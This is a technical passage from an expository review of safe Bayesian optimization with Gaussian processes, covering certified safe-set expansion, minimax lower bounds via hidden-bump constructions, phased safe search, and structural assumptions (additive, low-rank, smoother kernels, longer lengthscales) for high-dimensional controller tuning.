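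The disc count can be much higher than the number of evaluations needed to explore the safe set, as the quadrotor flights show. With ν = 3/2, l = 0.05 and β = 2, a margin of one prior standard deviation certifies a radius of 0.016, so covering the square of gains would take about 620 discs. Berkenkamp and colleagues made only 30 flights, which ended up spread over the whole safe set. The first three were close together near the starting controller, and later ones were further apart. The safe set filled only part of the square, some settings had larger margins, and the posterior combined information from neighbouring flights.

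### How neighbouring observations combine

A tight cluster of observations reveals the slope of the safety function as well as its value. Suppose the engineer knows that the margin at some input is exactly 1 and that the slope there is zero in every direction. Under the SE kernel, this additional knowledge reduces the posterior variance at distance r from 1 − exp(−r²/l²) to

1 − (1 + r²/l²) exp(−r²/l²).

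The certified distance then rises from 0.47l to 0.80l at β = 2, and from 0.10l to 0.37l at β = 10. A cluster needs d + 1 observations to determine the value and all d slopes. In ten dimensions, with β = 2, l = 0.3, all margins equal to 1 and all slopes zero, covering the cube would take at least 655,000 clusters of 11 observations, or 7.2 million observations instead of 120 million.

Higher derivatives help in the same way. If the engineer knew the value and every partial derivative up to order n at one point, the remaining variance at distance r would be the probability that a Poisson variable with mean r²/l² exceeds n. One lengthscale away, σ is 0.80 if she knows only the value, 0.51 if she also knows the slopes, 0.28 with the second derivatives added and 0.14 with the third. The value and the derivatives up to third order make up 10 quantities in two dimensions and 286 in ten. Their number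 grows only like d³, so the exponential growth comes from the number of one-lengthscale neighbourhoods in the cube, not from the difficulty of learning the function well within each one.

Estimating slopes takes many more trials when measurements are noisy. The function's values at two inputs a tenth of a lengthscale apart typically differ by about 0.1. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, a single pair of measurements gives this difference with an error of 0.14, which is larger than the difference itself. Reducing the error to 0.01 would take 200 measurements at each input. Placing the inputs further apart makes the difference easier to measure but gives a less accurate slope.

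### The Lipschitz certificate

Without noise, the Lipschitz rule in the LoSBO algorithm of Fiedler and colleagues certifies every input within m/L of a trial with margin m.

For one observation, this distance and the one from the Gaussian process are closely related. Under the SE kernel, a function with norm at most B changes by at most B√(2(1 − ρ)) between two inputs, which is at most Br/l. So L = B/l is a valid Lipschitz constant, and the radius is lm/B. With B = 2 and m = 1 this is 0.50l, compared with 0.47l from the Gaussian process if β equals B. The largest radius that the norm bound and this one observation can certify is 0.54l, so both certificates are close to the best possible.

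As information gain raises the multiplier β, the radius certified by the Gaussian process shrinks, while the Lipschitz radius stays the same. At β = 10, the Gaussian process certifies only 0.10l, compared with 0.50l for the Lipschitz rule. With a cluster of observations, the Gaussian process can certify the larger radius, because it uses estimated slopes and the Lipschitz rule does not. For a value of 1 and zero slopes, it certifies 0.80l at β = 2, but only 0.37l at β = 10, which is still less than the Lipschitz radius.

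The number of balls needed to cover the domain still grows exponentially with dimension when a Lipschitz certificate replaces the Gaussian process one. With l = 0.3 the Lipschitz radius is 0.15, and covering the ten-dimensional cube takes at least 68 million balls. An engineer with direct evidence for a smaller L can use larger balls, but halving L lowers this bound by a factor of only 2^d, to about 66,000.

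### Extrapolating from inside the certified set

A safe learner takes all its measurements inside the certified set, but the set grows only if the confidence intervals outside it become narrow enough. In *Transductive Active Learning*, Hübotter, Treven and colleagues (2024) analyse learners that may sample in one set and want to predict the function in another. They define the irreducible uncertainty at x as the variance that would remain there if the learner knew the function exactly on the whole set it may sample. This variance is zero inside that set and usually positive outside it, and no number of trials can lower σ_t(x) below its square root, η(x).

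Suppose a learner using the Matérn kernel with ν = 3/2 and a single input knows the safety function exactly on a long interval, and at the right-hand edge the margin is 1 and the slope is zero. Beyond the edge, the prediction depends only on that margin and slope. The lower bound stays above zero for another 0.41l at β = 2 and 0.12l at β = 10. One exact observation at the edge would certify 0.32l and 0.06l, so unlimited data from the rest of the interval adds less than a tenth of a lengthscale. For ν = 1/2 it adds nothing, because functions this rough have no usable slope. To get further, the learner has to measure at the new edge.

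With the SE kernel, by contrast, the irreducible uncertainty is zero in principle, because the functions in its RKHS are so smooth that exact knowledge on any small interval determines them everywhere. But this relies on derivatives of every order, and estimates of high derivatives from noisy measurements improve extremely slowly. If the learner can sample only the points of a finite grid, some uncertainty remains away from those points even with unlimited repeats.

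Under the random-draw assumption, and if later samples never tell more than earlier ones, Hübotter and colleagues bound the variance outside the sampled set by

η(x)² + Cγ/√n,

where n is the number of trials, C is a constant, and γ is the most information that n trials in the set can give about the target inputs. For targets inside the set, their bound is of order γ/n. The guaranteed rate is thus much slower for extrapolation. Inserting the general growth rate for a Matérn kernel, the second term shrinks only if d < 2ν. For a fixed function with a bounded norm, the error bound also contains the multiplier β_n. With the standard adaptive multiplier, the corresponding condition becomes d < 2ν/3, which for ν = 5/2 allows a single input. These conditions come from upper bounds, and γ can be much smaller if the learner only wants to know about a few targets.

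The multiplier β_n also scales the irreducible part η(x), so the interval at an outside input extends at least β_nη(x) to each side. If the certified set stays the same while β_n grows, further trials eventually widen the interval. In the example with ν = 3/2, an input 0.3l beyond the edge qualifies at β = 2, but at β = 10 it fails to qualify even if the function is known perfectly inside the certified set.

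The choice of trials inside the safe set also matters. Hübotter and colleagues point out that always sampling the most uncertain target within reach may never reduce uncertainty elsewhere to its irreducible level. They instead choose the safe input that most reduces uncertainty about the targets, wherever the targets lie.

### Why expansion stops

There are four common reasons why the certified set stops growing. An engineer cannot tell from the set's size which one applies, but she can usually find out by computation, without running more trials.

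**The safe set cannot expand any further.** In this case, the confidence intervals along its edge are narrow and lie close to the safety threshold. If SafeOpt's check for expanders finds none, even at fine resolution, the search has finished. One of Berkenkamp and colleagues' later quadrotor experiments ended this way. They tuned the time constant and damping ratio of a nonlinear controller until the safe region could not expand without violating a constraint. Without the safety constraint, the search explored a larger region and eventually tried an unsafe setting, which suggests that the edge reflected a real safety limit.

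Other safe regions may exist beyond an unsafe gap. In *Global Safe Sequential Learning via Efficient Knowledge Transfer*, Li, Duennbier and colleagues (2024) explain theoretically why methods that learn from a single task do not find them. Uncertainty rises again beyond the edge of the data, so the lower bound on the far side of the gap stays negative. To reach the far side, the engineer needs a safe starting point in each region or data from a related system. Li and colleagues model the two systems jointly so that they can use earlier data from the related system, for example a simulation, to certify inputs across the gap. The certificate then also depends on how well the joint model describes the relation between the systems.

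**The widths near the edge shrink too slowly.** The posterior mean at the edge is clearly positive, but the intervals are still wide and each trial narrows them only slightly. Since σ_t does not depend on the measured values, the engineer can calculate how far the widths would fall after 10 or 100 more trials without running them. If the lower bound outside the set would then rise above zero with the mean unchanged, she can expect more trials to help.

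Small margins make this worse, because the certified distance is nearly proportional to the margin. Suppose the margin falls steadily from 1 to 0 over one lengthscale, and the learner makes one exact observation per step. With β = 2, each step covers about half the remaining distance to the true boundary, and the margin drops below 0.1 after four steps. With β = 10, each step covers a tenth of the remaining distance, and reaching the same margin takes 22 steps. If observations are noisy, each step also requires repeated measurements. Bottero and colleagues built a one-dimensional test around this difficulty. Between the starting point at 0 and the best safe setting, the safety function stays very close to the threshold until 2.3, so an algorithm has to learn it very accurately there before it can pass. SafeOpt took longer to get through when its Lipschitz constant was too high or too low.

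**The multiplier β grows faster than the standard deviation falls.** Newly computed lower bounds then drop at inputs the learner has stopped measuring. With one exact observation of 1, an input at 0.3l is certified safe at β = 2 but not at β = 10. An engineer can test for this problem by recomputing the certified set with the same data and the multiplier from an earlier round. If the set becomes larger, the growth of β was limiting it. The larger set can't be used for real trials, because the smaller multiplier is not valid for the later data.

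In most of the theory, inputs stay certified once they have been certified. Bottero and colleagues take the union of each new safe set with all earlier ones, and Prajapat and colleagues keep the highest lower bound found so far at each input. Both methods are valid because their confidence theorem covers all rounds at once. The practical version of SafeOpt by Berkenkamp and colleagues uses only the latest intervals and the starting set, so its certified set can shrink. Keeping old certificates is riskier if an engineer fixes the multiplier by hand, because one overly optimistic interval would leave an unsafe input in the set permanently. Even when it is valid, keeping old certificates only preserves the set, and new inputs must still qualify under the current multiplier.

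**The candidate grid is too coarse.** The certified region around the data may contain no grid point that the learner hasn't already certified. The set then often fails to grow from the beginning, however precisely the engineer measures the starting points. She can test for this by computing the lower bound at points between the grid and the data, which requires no trials. If the bound is positive at some of them, the grid is too coarse.

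A regular grid on the unit cube needs at least nine values per axis for neighbouring points to lie within a certified distance of 0.142. That makes 81 points in two dimensions and about 3.5 billion in ten. Random candidates are also too sparse, since among a million points drawn at random from the ten-dimensional cube, the expected number within 0.142 of a given observation is less than 0.01. Wei, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems*, attribute the difficulty safe methods have above ten parameters to sparse discretisation. A set that never grows could result from sparse discretisation or from a multiplier that is too large from the start, so the off-grid test is still worth running.

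A finite grid may also contain no points on the boundary, which *Safe Bayesian Optimization for Complex Control Systems via Additive Gaussian Processes* (2024) defines as the inputs where a lower bound exactly equals its threshold. The method therefore accepts candidates with a lower bound within a small tolerance of its threshold or, if there are none, those with the smallest margin. This always gives the algorithm somewhere to sample, but it doesn't put any new candidates within the certified distance.

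Searching a continuous region avoids the need for a grid. A variant of LoSBO by Fiedler and colleagues does this by running a local search inside each certified ball. Bottero and colleagues also work with continuous inputs, but their method searches over a safe input and a target together, which doubles the dimension of the search. For high-dimensional problems, they restrict each round to a random line. With 100 evenly spaced points, neighbors on even the longest line through a ten-dimensional unit cube are only 0.03 apart, well within the certified distance of 0.142. The learner can then take a step along the line, but it still has to find the directions in which the safe region extends.

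## Whether any algorithm could do better

The convergence theorems bound the number of evaluations that particular algorithms need, but another algorithm might need far fewer. A lower bound limits the possible improvement because it applies to every rule for choosing inputs. The standard proof uses a function with a small bump at an unknown place in the cube and bounds from below the number of evaluations any learner needs to find it. Scarlett, Bogunovic and Cevher used this argument in 2017 for optimization with noisy measurements. *On Lower Bounds for Standard and Robust Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (Cai and Scarlett, 2021) gives a simpler proof.

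### Searching for a hidden bump

Suppose the function is zero everywhere except for one bump of height 2ε and width w. A learner that guarantees a point within ε of the maximum must return a point on the upper half of the bump. The cube has about M = (1/w)^d non-overlapping positions for the bump, and a measurement that misses it gives no information about which of the remaining positions is the right one.

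Cai and Scarlett count the evaluations by comparing two functions. The first has a bump of height 2ε in region m. The second has the same bump and another, of height 4ε, in region m′. A successful learner returns a point in m for the first function and a point in m′ for the second. The functions differ only in m′, so the learner can tell them apart only by measuring there.

With normal noise of standard deviation σ, one measurement in m′ provides at most 8ε²/σ² of evidence, measured as an expected log-likelihood ratio. To succeed with probability at least 1 − δ on both functions, the learner needs an average of at least ln(1/(2.4δ)). The same requirement holds for every place other than m, and measurements in one place give no evidence about another, so the total is at least

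T ≥ (M − 1) · (σ²/(8ε²)) · ln(1/(2.4δ)).

A learner that decides for itself when to stop needs at least this many evaluations on average.

Many bumps can fit in the domain even when each one is wide. The function 2εk(·, x₀) is a bump about two lengthscales across at half its height, with norm 2ε. We can place one at each point of the earlier quadrotor lattice (25 for two gains, 15,625 for six). These bumps overlap slightly, which lowers the bound by about 2 percent. With ε = σ = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, any algorithm needs at least 11 evaluations for two gains and about 7,200 for six. This result holds for every norm bound B above 0.46, so the six-gain problem is hard even with a modest norm.

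### How narrow the bump can be

When ε is small compared with B, the norm bound allows narrower bumps. A bump of height h and width w consists mostly of waves with frequencies up to about 1/w. Its total power is of order h²w^d, and its squared norm is the sum over all frequencies of the power at each frequency divided by the kernel's weight there.

For the Matérn kernel, the weight at frequency 1/w is of order w^(2ν+d). The squared norm is therefore of order h²w^(−2ν), and the norm is of order hw^(−ν). Halving the width multiplies the norm by 2^ν. Setting h = 2ε and the norm equal to B gives

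w of order (ε/B)^(1/ν), and M of order (B/ε)^(d/ν).

Cai and Scarlett use the smooth bump exp(−1/(1 − ‖x‖²)), which is exactly zero outside a ball of radius 1, and rescale it to width w. Bull had used the same bump in 2011 for measurements without noise.

For the SE kernel, the weight at frequency ω falls like exp(−l²ω²/2), so the norm grows roughly like h·exp(l²/(4w²)). This gives

w of order l/√(ln(B/ε)), and M of order (ln(B/ε))^(d/2),

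where the order of M leaves out a factor that depends on l. A function that vanishes outside a ball has an infinite norm under this kernel, because it contains too much power at high frequencies. Scarlett and his coauthors instead limited the frequencies. Their bump is nonzero almost everywhere, but it decays faster than any power of distance, so bumps at other places add little to a measurement.

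Multiplying M by the evaluations needed in each place gives the lower bounds for a fixed B, σ and δ:

Matérn: of order (1/ε)^(2+d/ν)

SE: of order (1/ε)² (ln(1/ε))^(d/2).

The Matérn exponent equals the one derived earlier for a multiplier that does not grow. No analysis or selection rule can lower it unless the engineer assumes more about the function.

### A narrower bump on the sphere

The SE results left a gap, because the best known algorithms need a power of about d on the logarithm and the lower bound had only d/2. In 2026 Iwazaki closed most of it for functions on a sphere. The domain is the d-dimensional surface of a ball in d + 1 coordinates. There, finding a point within ε of the maximum takes at least on the order of

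(1/ε)² (ln(1/ε))^d / (ln ln(1/ε))^d

evaluations. The best upper bound agrees with this apart from logarithmic factors whose powers do not depend on d. For six inputs, going from ε = 0.01 to ε = 0.0001 multiplies the logarithmic factor by 8 in the old bound and by up to 64 in the new one.

The improvement comes from a narrower bump. Iwazaki builds it from spherical harmonics, adding all of them up to some degree N in proportions that concentrate the sum at one point. On a circle, the sum is proportional to

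1 + 2(cos θ + cos 2θ + … + cos Nθ),

where θ is the angle from the peak. It equals 2N + 1 at the peak and first reaches zero at θ = 2π/(2N + 1), so the width is of order 1/N.

The kernel's eigenvalues limit how large N can be. On the sphere, they fall roughly like n^(−n) with the degree n, so a bump of height 2ε has a norm of roughly εN^(N/2). This norm stays below B if N is at most of order ln(B/ε)/ln ln(B/ε). The new bump therefore has a width of order ln ln(B/ε)/ln(B/ε), compared with 1/√(ln(B/ε)) for the old one. About N^d such bumps fit on the sphere. The proof allows for a second high region on the opposite side of the sphere, which changes only the constant.

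For the cube, the proven exponent is still d/2. Iwazaki tried the same construction with the known eigenfunctions for normally distributed inputs, but it gave no improvement. He suspects this is because the normal distribution extends to infinity while the cube is bounded, and suggests using the eigenfunctions for uniformly distributed inputs instead. These are harder to analyse because they have no convenient explicit form. The sharp information-gain rate on the cube also contains (log T/log log T)^d, so an exponent of d is plausible there too. However, a large information gain alone does not prove that finding the maximum is hard.

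### What the bound covers in a safe search

In the hidden-bump argument, the learner can measure anywhere. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to safe control. There, the learner controls a system with unknown dynamics, such as a drone in wind. It must satisfy the constraints at all times and cannot return to its starting state between trials.

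Their proof turns an ordinary optimization problem into a control problem. The planning horizon is two steps, the reward equals the state, and the next state is f(u) plus noise, where u is the control input. The allowed states cover such a wide range that the constraint never matters. Finding a nearly optimal policy then means finding a u that nearly maximizes f, which requires as many samples as the 2017 lower bound. Because their algorithm assumes bounded noise, the proof truncates Gaussian noise at σ√(2 ln(n/δ)) for n samples. It also assumes that δ is below 1/8 and that ε is small relative to B.

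The exponent in the theorem contains the number of state coordinates. But in the proof, f depends only on the control input, so the argument as written supports an exponent based on the number of control coordinates. The simulated drone has two control coordinates, which are thrust forces, and six state coordinates.

Every action in this construction is safe from the start, so the bound reflects how hard it is to find a good policy, but not how hard it is to enlarge a safe set.

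A variation of the argument also gives a bound for enlargement, though this is an inference from Cai and Scarlett's lemma, not a result they state. Suppose the true safety margin is ε everywhere and the engineer uses ε as the prior mean, so B limits only deviations from it. Compare this function with one that dips by slightly more than ε in one place. A learner that promises to certify everything with margin ε must certify the centre of that place under the first function. Under the second, the centre is unsafe, so a safe learner may certify it with probability at most δ.

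Each measurement near the possible dip provides at most about ε²/(2σ²) of evidence, so the learner needs on average about (2σ²/ε²) ln(1/(2.4δ)) measurements for each place where a dip could be. For the quadrotor lattice with ε = σ = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the total is about 175 trials for two gains and 115,000 for six. Six gains would still require about 1,150 trials if the margin were 1 everywhere, the engineer knew to use 1 as the prior mean, and B were slightly above 1.

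These numbers could be too low for a safe learner, because the argument allows measurements anywhere. A safe learner can approach a possible dip only through inputs it has already certified, so it may have to measure from further away. The argument does not show how many extra measurements this might require.

An engineer who only wants a good setting can avoid certifying the whole cube. The algorithm of Prajapat and colleagues stops once the reward it can guarantee is close to the highest reward that is still plausible. In favourable cases this happens long before it has learned the dynamics everywhere. But their bound on the exploration time does not improve, because in the worst case the algorithm still has to explore everything.

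### Functions drawn from the prior

A function with a hidden bump is unusual because it is flat nearly everywhere, and the proof makes the bump lower as the number of trials grows so that the search uses all of them. A function drawn from a Gaussian process typically has peaks whose height doesn't depend on the number of trials, and a learner can find the highest one and stay near it.

In 2025 Iwazaki analysed GP-UCB, the rule that always tries the input with the highest upper bound, on such functions. For the SE kernel, he showed that the total regret over T trials (the sum of their shortfalls from the maximum) is, with high probability, of order

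√(T ln²T).

The earlier bound by Srinivas and colleagues was √(T (ln T)^(d+2)). For six inputs, the newer bound lowers the power of ln T under the root from 8 to 2. For the Matérn kernel, the total regret is of order √T, apart from logarithmic factors, if ν > 2 and 2ν + d ≤ ν². These conditions require ν to be at least 2.73 for two inputs and 3.65 for six.

The proof uses three properties that a randomly drawn function has with high probability. The function has a single highest point, every other local maximum is lower by some fixed gap, and near the highest point the function falls at least quadratically with distance. The older regret bound implies that the average regret shrinks. Most later trials must therefore lie within a small distance ρ of the highest point, where ρ² is of the order of the average regret.

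Trials inside such a small ball can distinguish few features of the function. Under a Matérn kernel, exact values at a fixed number of points in the ball leave an uncertainty of order ρ^ν. T noisy trials in the ball resolve only a limited number of directions as long as Tρ^(2ν) stays bounded. The average regret in the older bound is of order T^(−ν/(2ν+d)), ignoring logarithms, which makes ρ^(2ν) of order T^(−ν²/(2ν+d)). Tρ^(2ν) is therefore bounded exactly when 2ν + d ≤ ν². The information gain of the actual trials is far below γ_T, although γ_T has not changed.

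None of this contradicts the worst-case bound. The hidden bump is so low that a learner can satisfy the older regret bound with its trials spread over the whole cube instead of clustered together. The constants in the new rate also depend on d and on the particular function drawn, for example on the gap between its highest and second-highest peaks. Iwazaki does not bound the average regret over all draws, because it isn't known how these constants worsen for rare, difficult functions.

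### Mapping a boundary

A safe learner might achieve a similar improvement if its trials clustered near the boundary of the safe set. Iwazaki does not consider safety constraints, so what follows is an inference from his argument.

GP-UCB benefits because a maximum is a single point, and the region around it shrinks in all d directions. The boundary of a safe set is usually a surface of dimension d − 1. Trials that map this surface can gather in a thin layer around it, but they still have to spread along it. If the boundary is flat, the SE kernel between points on it is an SE kernel with d − 1 inputs. The maximum information gain on the boundary is then of order

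(log T)^d / (log log T)^(d−1),

so the exponent of log T falls only from d + 1 to d. For a Matérn kernel with ν = 5/2 and six inputs, the exponent of T falls from 0.55 to 0.50. In the solvable example with about a million trials, going from five coordinates to four reduces the number of directions at or above the noise from 15,504 to 4,845. This is a useful saving, but far from the effect of gathering around one point.

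SafeOpt would not automatically achieve even this saving, because it samples the candidate with the widest confidence interval, and its candidates include possible maximizers far from the boundary. If the best setting lies well inside the certified set, an algorithm designed only for good performance could eventually concentrate its trials there. This would reduce the number of trials needed in the final stage, after the algorithm has expanded the set to include that setting.

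### The part of the cost that comes from adaptive sampling

The lower bounds also let us separate unavoidable error from error due to the confidence interval. With the standard adaptive multiplier, the error bound after T trials is of order γ_T/√T. Vakili and colleagues prove a bound of order √(γ_T/T), apart from logarithmic factors, for maximum variance reduction, which always measures the most uncertain input and at the end returns the input with the highest posterior mean. For the Matérn kernel, this bound matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors.

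The two bounds differ by a factor of √γ_T in accuracy. Accuracy improves no faster than 1/√T, so closing this gap takes at least γ_T times as many trials. Lattimore's result rules out a narrower confidence interval for adaptive sampling in general, so a learner can avoid the extra trials only by changing how it chooses its inputs.

Maximum variance reduction is unsuitable for safe exploration because its first trials may be anywhere in the cube. Phased algorithms offer a compromise. In a typical phased algorithm, the learner chooses inputs within a phase by their posterior standard deviation alone. It uses the measurements only when the phase ends, to discard inputs that cannot be the best, then begins a new phase with the rest. Iwazaki reports that several methods based on non-adaptive sampling reach a total regret of order √(Tγ_T), while the standard bound for GP-UCB under the norm assumption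 is γ_T√T.

### Whether phases can be safe

Phases appear compatible with safety. The argument below combines Vakili and colleagues' fixed-design interval with the earlier width bound. It is again an inference rather than a published guarantee.

During each phase, the learner would keep its certified set fixed and repeatedly measure the most uncertain input in that set, then certify new inputs at the end before starting the next phase. The set depends on noise from earlier phases, but if noise is independent across trials, the new noise is independent of the set. The inputs chosen during a phase don't depend on that phase's measurements, so the fixed-design interval applies to its data. The learner would divide δ among the phases and grid points, which raises the multiplier only slightly.

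Every trial then lies in a set the learner has already certified, and the multiplier contains no information gain. But the learner must compute each phase's intervals without data from earlier phases, since combining the data would bring back the dependence on past noise. It can still keep the inputs it certified earlier.

The main drawback is the number of phases. An optimizer without safety constraints can search the whole domain in its first phase, but a safe learner must expand outward step by step. Suppose each phase reduces the confidence widths in the certified set to ε, and the learner extends the set using a Lipschitz constant L. Wherever the true margin is at least 2ε, the lower bound is at least ε, so the set grows by at least ε/L. Following a safe path of length s therefore takes at most about sL/ε phases, which adds one power of 1/ε to the total.

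For a Matérn kernel, each phase needs on the order of (1/ε)^(2+d/ν) trials, ignoring logarithmic factors, so the whole search needs on the order of (1/ε)^(3+d/ν) trials. With the adaptive multiplier and λ chosen for the accuracy, the exponent was 2 + 2d/ν. The phased search has the smaller exponent when d is greater than ν. The table gives the exponents of 1/ε for ν = 5/2.

| Input dimension d | Lower bound for any algorithm | Adaptive multiplier, λ chosen for the accuracy | Phased safe search (inferred) |
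|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.4 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| 10 | 6 | 10 | 7 |

With ten inputs, halving ε multiplies the number of trials by 1,024 under the adaptive guarantee, by 128 under the phased one and by at least 64 for any algorithm. So most of the gap between the adaptive guarantee and the lower bound could be avoidable in high dimension. The phased estimate assumes that s and L stay fixed as ε shrinks. If narrower safety margins open up longer, winding paths, the number of phases grows faster. Measurements may also continue within a phase after the data already justify a larger set, which matters when an engineer can run only a few dozen trials.

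## Structural assumptions that make the growth polynomial in dimension

The lower bounds cover every function with norm at most B under an SE or Matérn kernel, so an engineer searching ten or twenty gains has to assume more about the safety margin. Most of the assumptions below make a trial at one setting informative about settings that an ordinary kernel treats as unrelated. This lowers the information gain, but it also lets the learner certify settings far from any trial, which is dangerous if the assumption is false.

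### Linear functions

Suppose the safety margin is a weighted sum of the gains, w₁x₁ + … + w_dx_d. The matching kernel is xᵀx′, rescaled so that k(x, x) is at most 1. The kernel matrix of any T inputs then has rank at most d. Its nonzero eigenvalues sum to at most T, and the information gain is largest when all d of them are equal:

γ_T ≤ (d/2) ln(1 + T/(λd)).

This bound has the order d log T that Srinivas and colleagues give. With ten controller gains, 1,000 trials and λ = 1, it is 23, while the cap that grows linearly with T is 347. An engineer can allow some curvature by adding features. A quadratic function of ten controller gains has 66 coefficients, and the same argument bounds its information gain by 92.

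A controller's margin often rises until a gain reaches its best value and then falls, which violates linearity. If the learner has tried only settings below the peak, the linear model predicts that the margin keeps rising, so the learner may certify every higher gain as safe.

The margin may be linear in some inputs and not in others. Krause and Ong, in *Contextual Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, consider a robot whose performance depends linearly on d₁ features of its environment and smoothly on d₂ controller parameters. Their kernel is the product of a linear kernel and an SE kernel, so the unknown function is a sum of d₁ functions of the controller parameters, each multiplied by one feature. They prove that multiplying any kernel by one of rank d₁ gives a kernel whose maximum gain is at most d₁ times the original's, plus d₁ log T. The gain for their kernel is therefore at most of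 order d₁(log T)^(d₂+1), and only the number of nonlinear inputs appears in the exponent.

### Sums of low-dimensional parts

Each gain may instead affect the margin separately, so that g(x) = g₁(x₁) + … + g_d(x_d), where each gᵢ can be any smooth function of its own gain. The kernel is then a sum of one-coordinate kernels, or their average if k(x, x) must stay at 1.

Krause and Ong prove that the maximum gain for a sum of two kernels is at most the sum of their separate maximum gains plus 2 log T. To see why, suppose the learner measures g₁ + g₂ with noise. The unknown g₁ acts as extra noise, so the learner gains no more information about g₂ than it would by measuring g₂ alone. If it then knew g₂ exactly, subtracting g₂ would leave noisy measurements of g₁. Adding the information from the two steps gives the bound without the 2 log T term.

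A one-coordinate SE kernel has a gain of order at most (log T)², so the sum of d such kernels has a gain of order at most

d (log T)².

For one-coordinate Matérn parts, the maximum information gain is of order d·T^(1/(2ν+1)). In both cases the learner has to estimate d functions of one variable instead of one function of d variables. With ten gains as inputs and five points per axis, that is 50 values instead of 9.8 million.

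In *High Dimensional Bayesian Optimisation and Bandits via Additive Models*, Kandasamy, Schneider and Póczos (2015) allow parts that depend on up to m coordinates, with no coordinate in more than one part. Their bound for SE parts is of order d·m^m·(log T)^(m+1), which is linear in the dimension d and has exponents that depend on m instead of d. They later added a notice that Berkenkamp and Krause had found an error in their analysis, and flag it where they state their regret bounds. For fixed m, the rule for sums gives the same growth in d and T without their proof.

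If the engineer doesn't know which gains interact, she can include a part for every group of m gains. For SE parts, Kandasamy and colleagues give a maximum information gain of order d^m·m^(m+1)·(log T)^(m+1). This is still polynomial in d, but ten gains need 45 parts to cover every pair and 120 to cover every triple. She can also try to infer the grouping from data. Ten gains can be split into five pairs in 945 ways, so Kandasamy and colleagues draw a few groupings at random and keep the one that best explains the measurements. A safety guarantee that uses this grouping depends on the grouping being right.

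Kandasamy and colleagues also reduce the computation needed to find the next input. Their upper bound adds the uncertainties of the separate parts, so they can maximise it one group at a time. A safe learner can't do this directly, because whether a value of one gain is safe depends on the values of the others.

A product such as x₁x₂ is the simplest function that violates the one-coordinate model. For example, raising two gains together might destabilise the robot even if raising either one alone is harmless.

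### A few unknown directions

The margin might depend on all the gains but only through m linear combinations of them, such as the sum of two gains and the difference of two others. Then f(x) = g(Ax), where A is a matrix with m orthogonal rows and g is a function of m variables. If the engineer knows A, the problem has m input dimensions, and the maximum information gain under the SE kernel is of order at most (log T)^(m+1).

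When A is unknown, the learner has to find it first. *High-Dimensional Gaussian Process Bandits* (Djolonga, Krause and Cevher) does this with gradients. By the chain rule, the gradient of f at any point is a linear combination of the rows of A, so a matrix of gradients from many points has rank at most m. Its leading m singular vectors recover the directions along which f varies.

The learner can't measure gradients, so it compares f(x + hφ) with f(x) for random directions φ and a small step h. Each comparison gives one number about the gradient at x. A method for recovering low-rank matrices then reconstructs the whole matrix from fewer numbers than it has entries. Without noise, this stage takes on the order of

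m³d² log²(1/δ)

evaluations. After that, the regret is at most twice the bound for a learner that knew A from the start. For two directions among ten gains, m³d² is 800. Noise makes the first stage much more expensive, because dividing by h also magnifies the noise. Djolonga and colleagues therefore repeat each measurement at least on the order of 1/h² times.

An error in the estimated directions stretches the function that the learner observes, which raises its norm, and leaves part of the true function out of the model. Djolonga and colleagues bound both effects in terms of the angles between the true and estimated directions. Suppose m = 2, both angles are 5 degrees, and no derivative of g up to second order exceeds 1. The norm then rises by less than half a percent, but the model can be wrong by up to 0.25 on a ball of radius 1. Increasing B would therefore do little to correct the confidence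 interval.

This first stage is not safe, because it evaluates random points on a sphere near the edge of the domain, whereas a safe learner can compare values only inside its certified set. If the starting set is small, a gain that matters only further out barely affects the gradients inside it, and the learner will leave that gain out of A. The method also assumes that all m directions can be identified from the second derivatives of g at the centre.

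The assumption is violated if f varies even slightly along a direction the model leaves out. The model treats f as constant along all such directions, so one safe trial certifies settings at any distance along them.

### Smoother kernels

The Matérn rate T^(d/(2ν+d)) depends only on the ratio of ν to d. If an engineer sets ν = d, the information gain is of order T^(1/3) in every dimension d. The earlier evaluation counts also stop depending on dimension. When λ is chosen for the target accuracy ε, the guarantee needs on the order of (1/ε)⁴ evaluations, and the lower bound is of order (1/ε)³.

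With ν = d, the polynomial growth depends on assuming smoother functions as the dimension d increases. Halving the width of a bump multiplies its norm by 2^d, so if the norm bound B stays fixed, narrow bumps drop out of the function class as d grows. At d = 10, a finite norm requires square-integrable derivatives up to order 15.

Many safety margins have infinite norm under this kernel because they have kinks. If the margin is the distance to the nearest obstacle, it has a kink wherever a different obstacle becomes the nearest. A kink also occurs where a motor reaches its maximum force and the response abruptly stops changing.

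Even when the exponent is constant, the factor in front can still be exponential in d. The SE kernel is the limit of infinite smoothness, yet it had 184,756 directions at or above the noise in the solvable example with ten input dimensions. A smoother kernel helps the learner interpolate within a few lengthscales, but it doesn't reduce the number of lengthscale-wide cells in the cube.

### Longer lengthscales

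Longer lengthscales do reduce that number. In *Vanilla Bayesian Optimization Performs Great in High Dimensions*, Hvarfner, Hellsten and Nardi (2024) measure a model's complexity by its maximum information gain. They argue that high-dimensional problems are hard because of the complexity the engineer assumes, rather than the number of coordinates. Using the SE kernel with a fixed lengthscale of 0.5, they compared the information gain of points spread evenly over the cube with that of fully independent points. In 18 input dimensions, the two curves separated visibly only after about 3,000 points. In 24, they still looked the same after 5,000.

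The typical distance between random points in the cube is √(d/6), which explains this result. At that distance, a lengthscale of 0.5 gives a correlation of 0.14 for six inputs and 0.0003 for 24. Hvarfner and colleagues therefore let the lengthscale grow as √d, which keeps the typical correlation constant. They do this by giving each lengthscale a prior whose most likely value rises from 0.5 at d = 6 to 2.0 at d = 100. *BO-Arena* (2026), a benchmark for high-dimensional optimization, calls this kind of prior arguably the simplest solution so far.

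Hvarfner and colleagues support the scaling with simulations, but a bound follows from writing the SE kernel as a series. With x measured from the centre of the cube,

k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x‖²/(2l²)) exp(−‖x′‖²/(2l²)) Σ (xᵀx′/l²)ⁿ/n!.

There are C(d+N, N) polynomial features of degree N or lower. The prior variance they miss at x is the probability that a Poisson variable with mean ‖x‖²/l² exceeds N. If l = 0.5 at d = 6 and grows as √d, this mean is 6 at the corners of the cube in every dimension. The degree the learner needs then depends on T/λ but not on d, so the effective dimension is at most polynomial in d.

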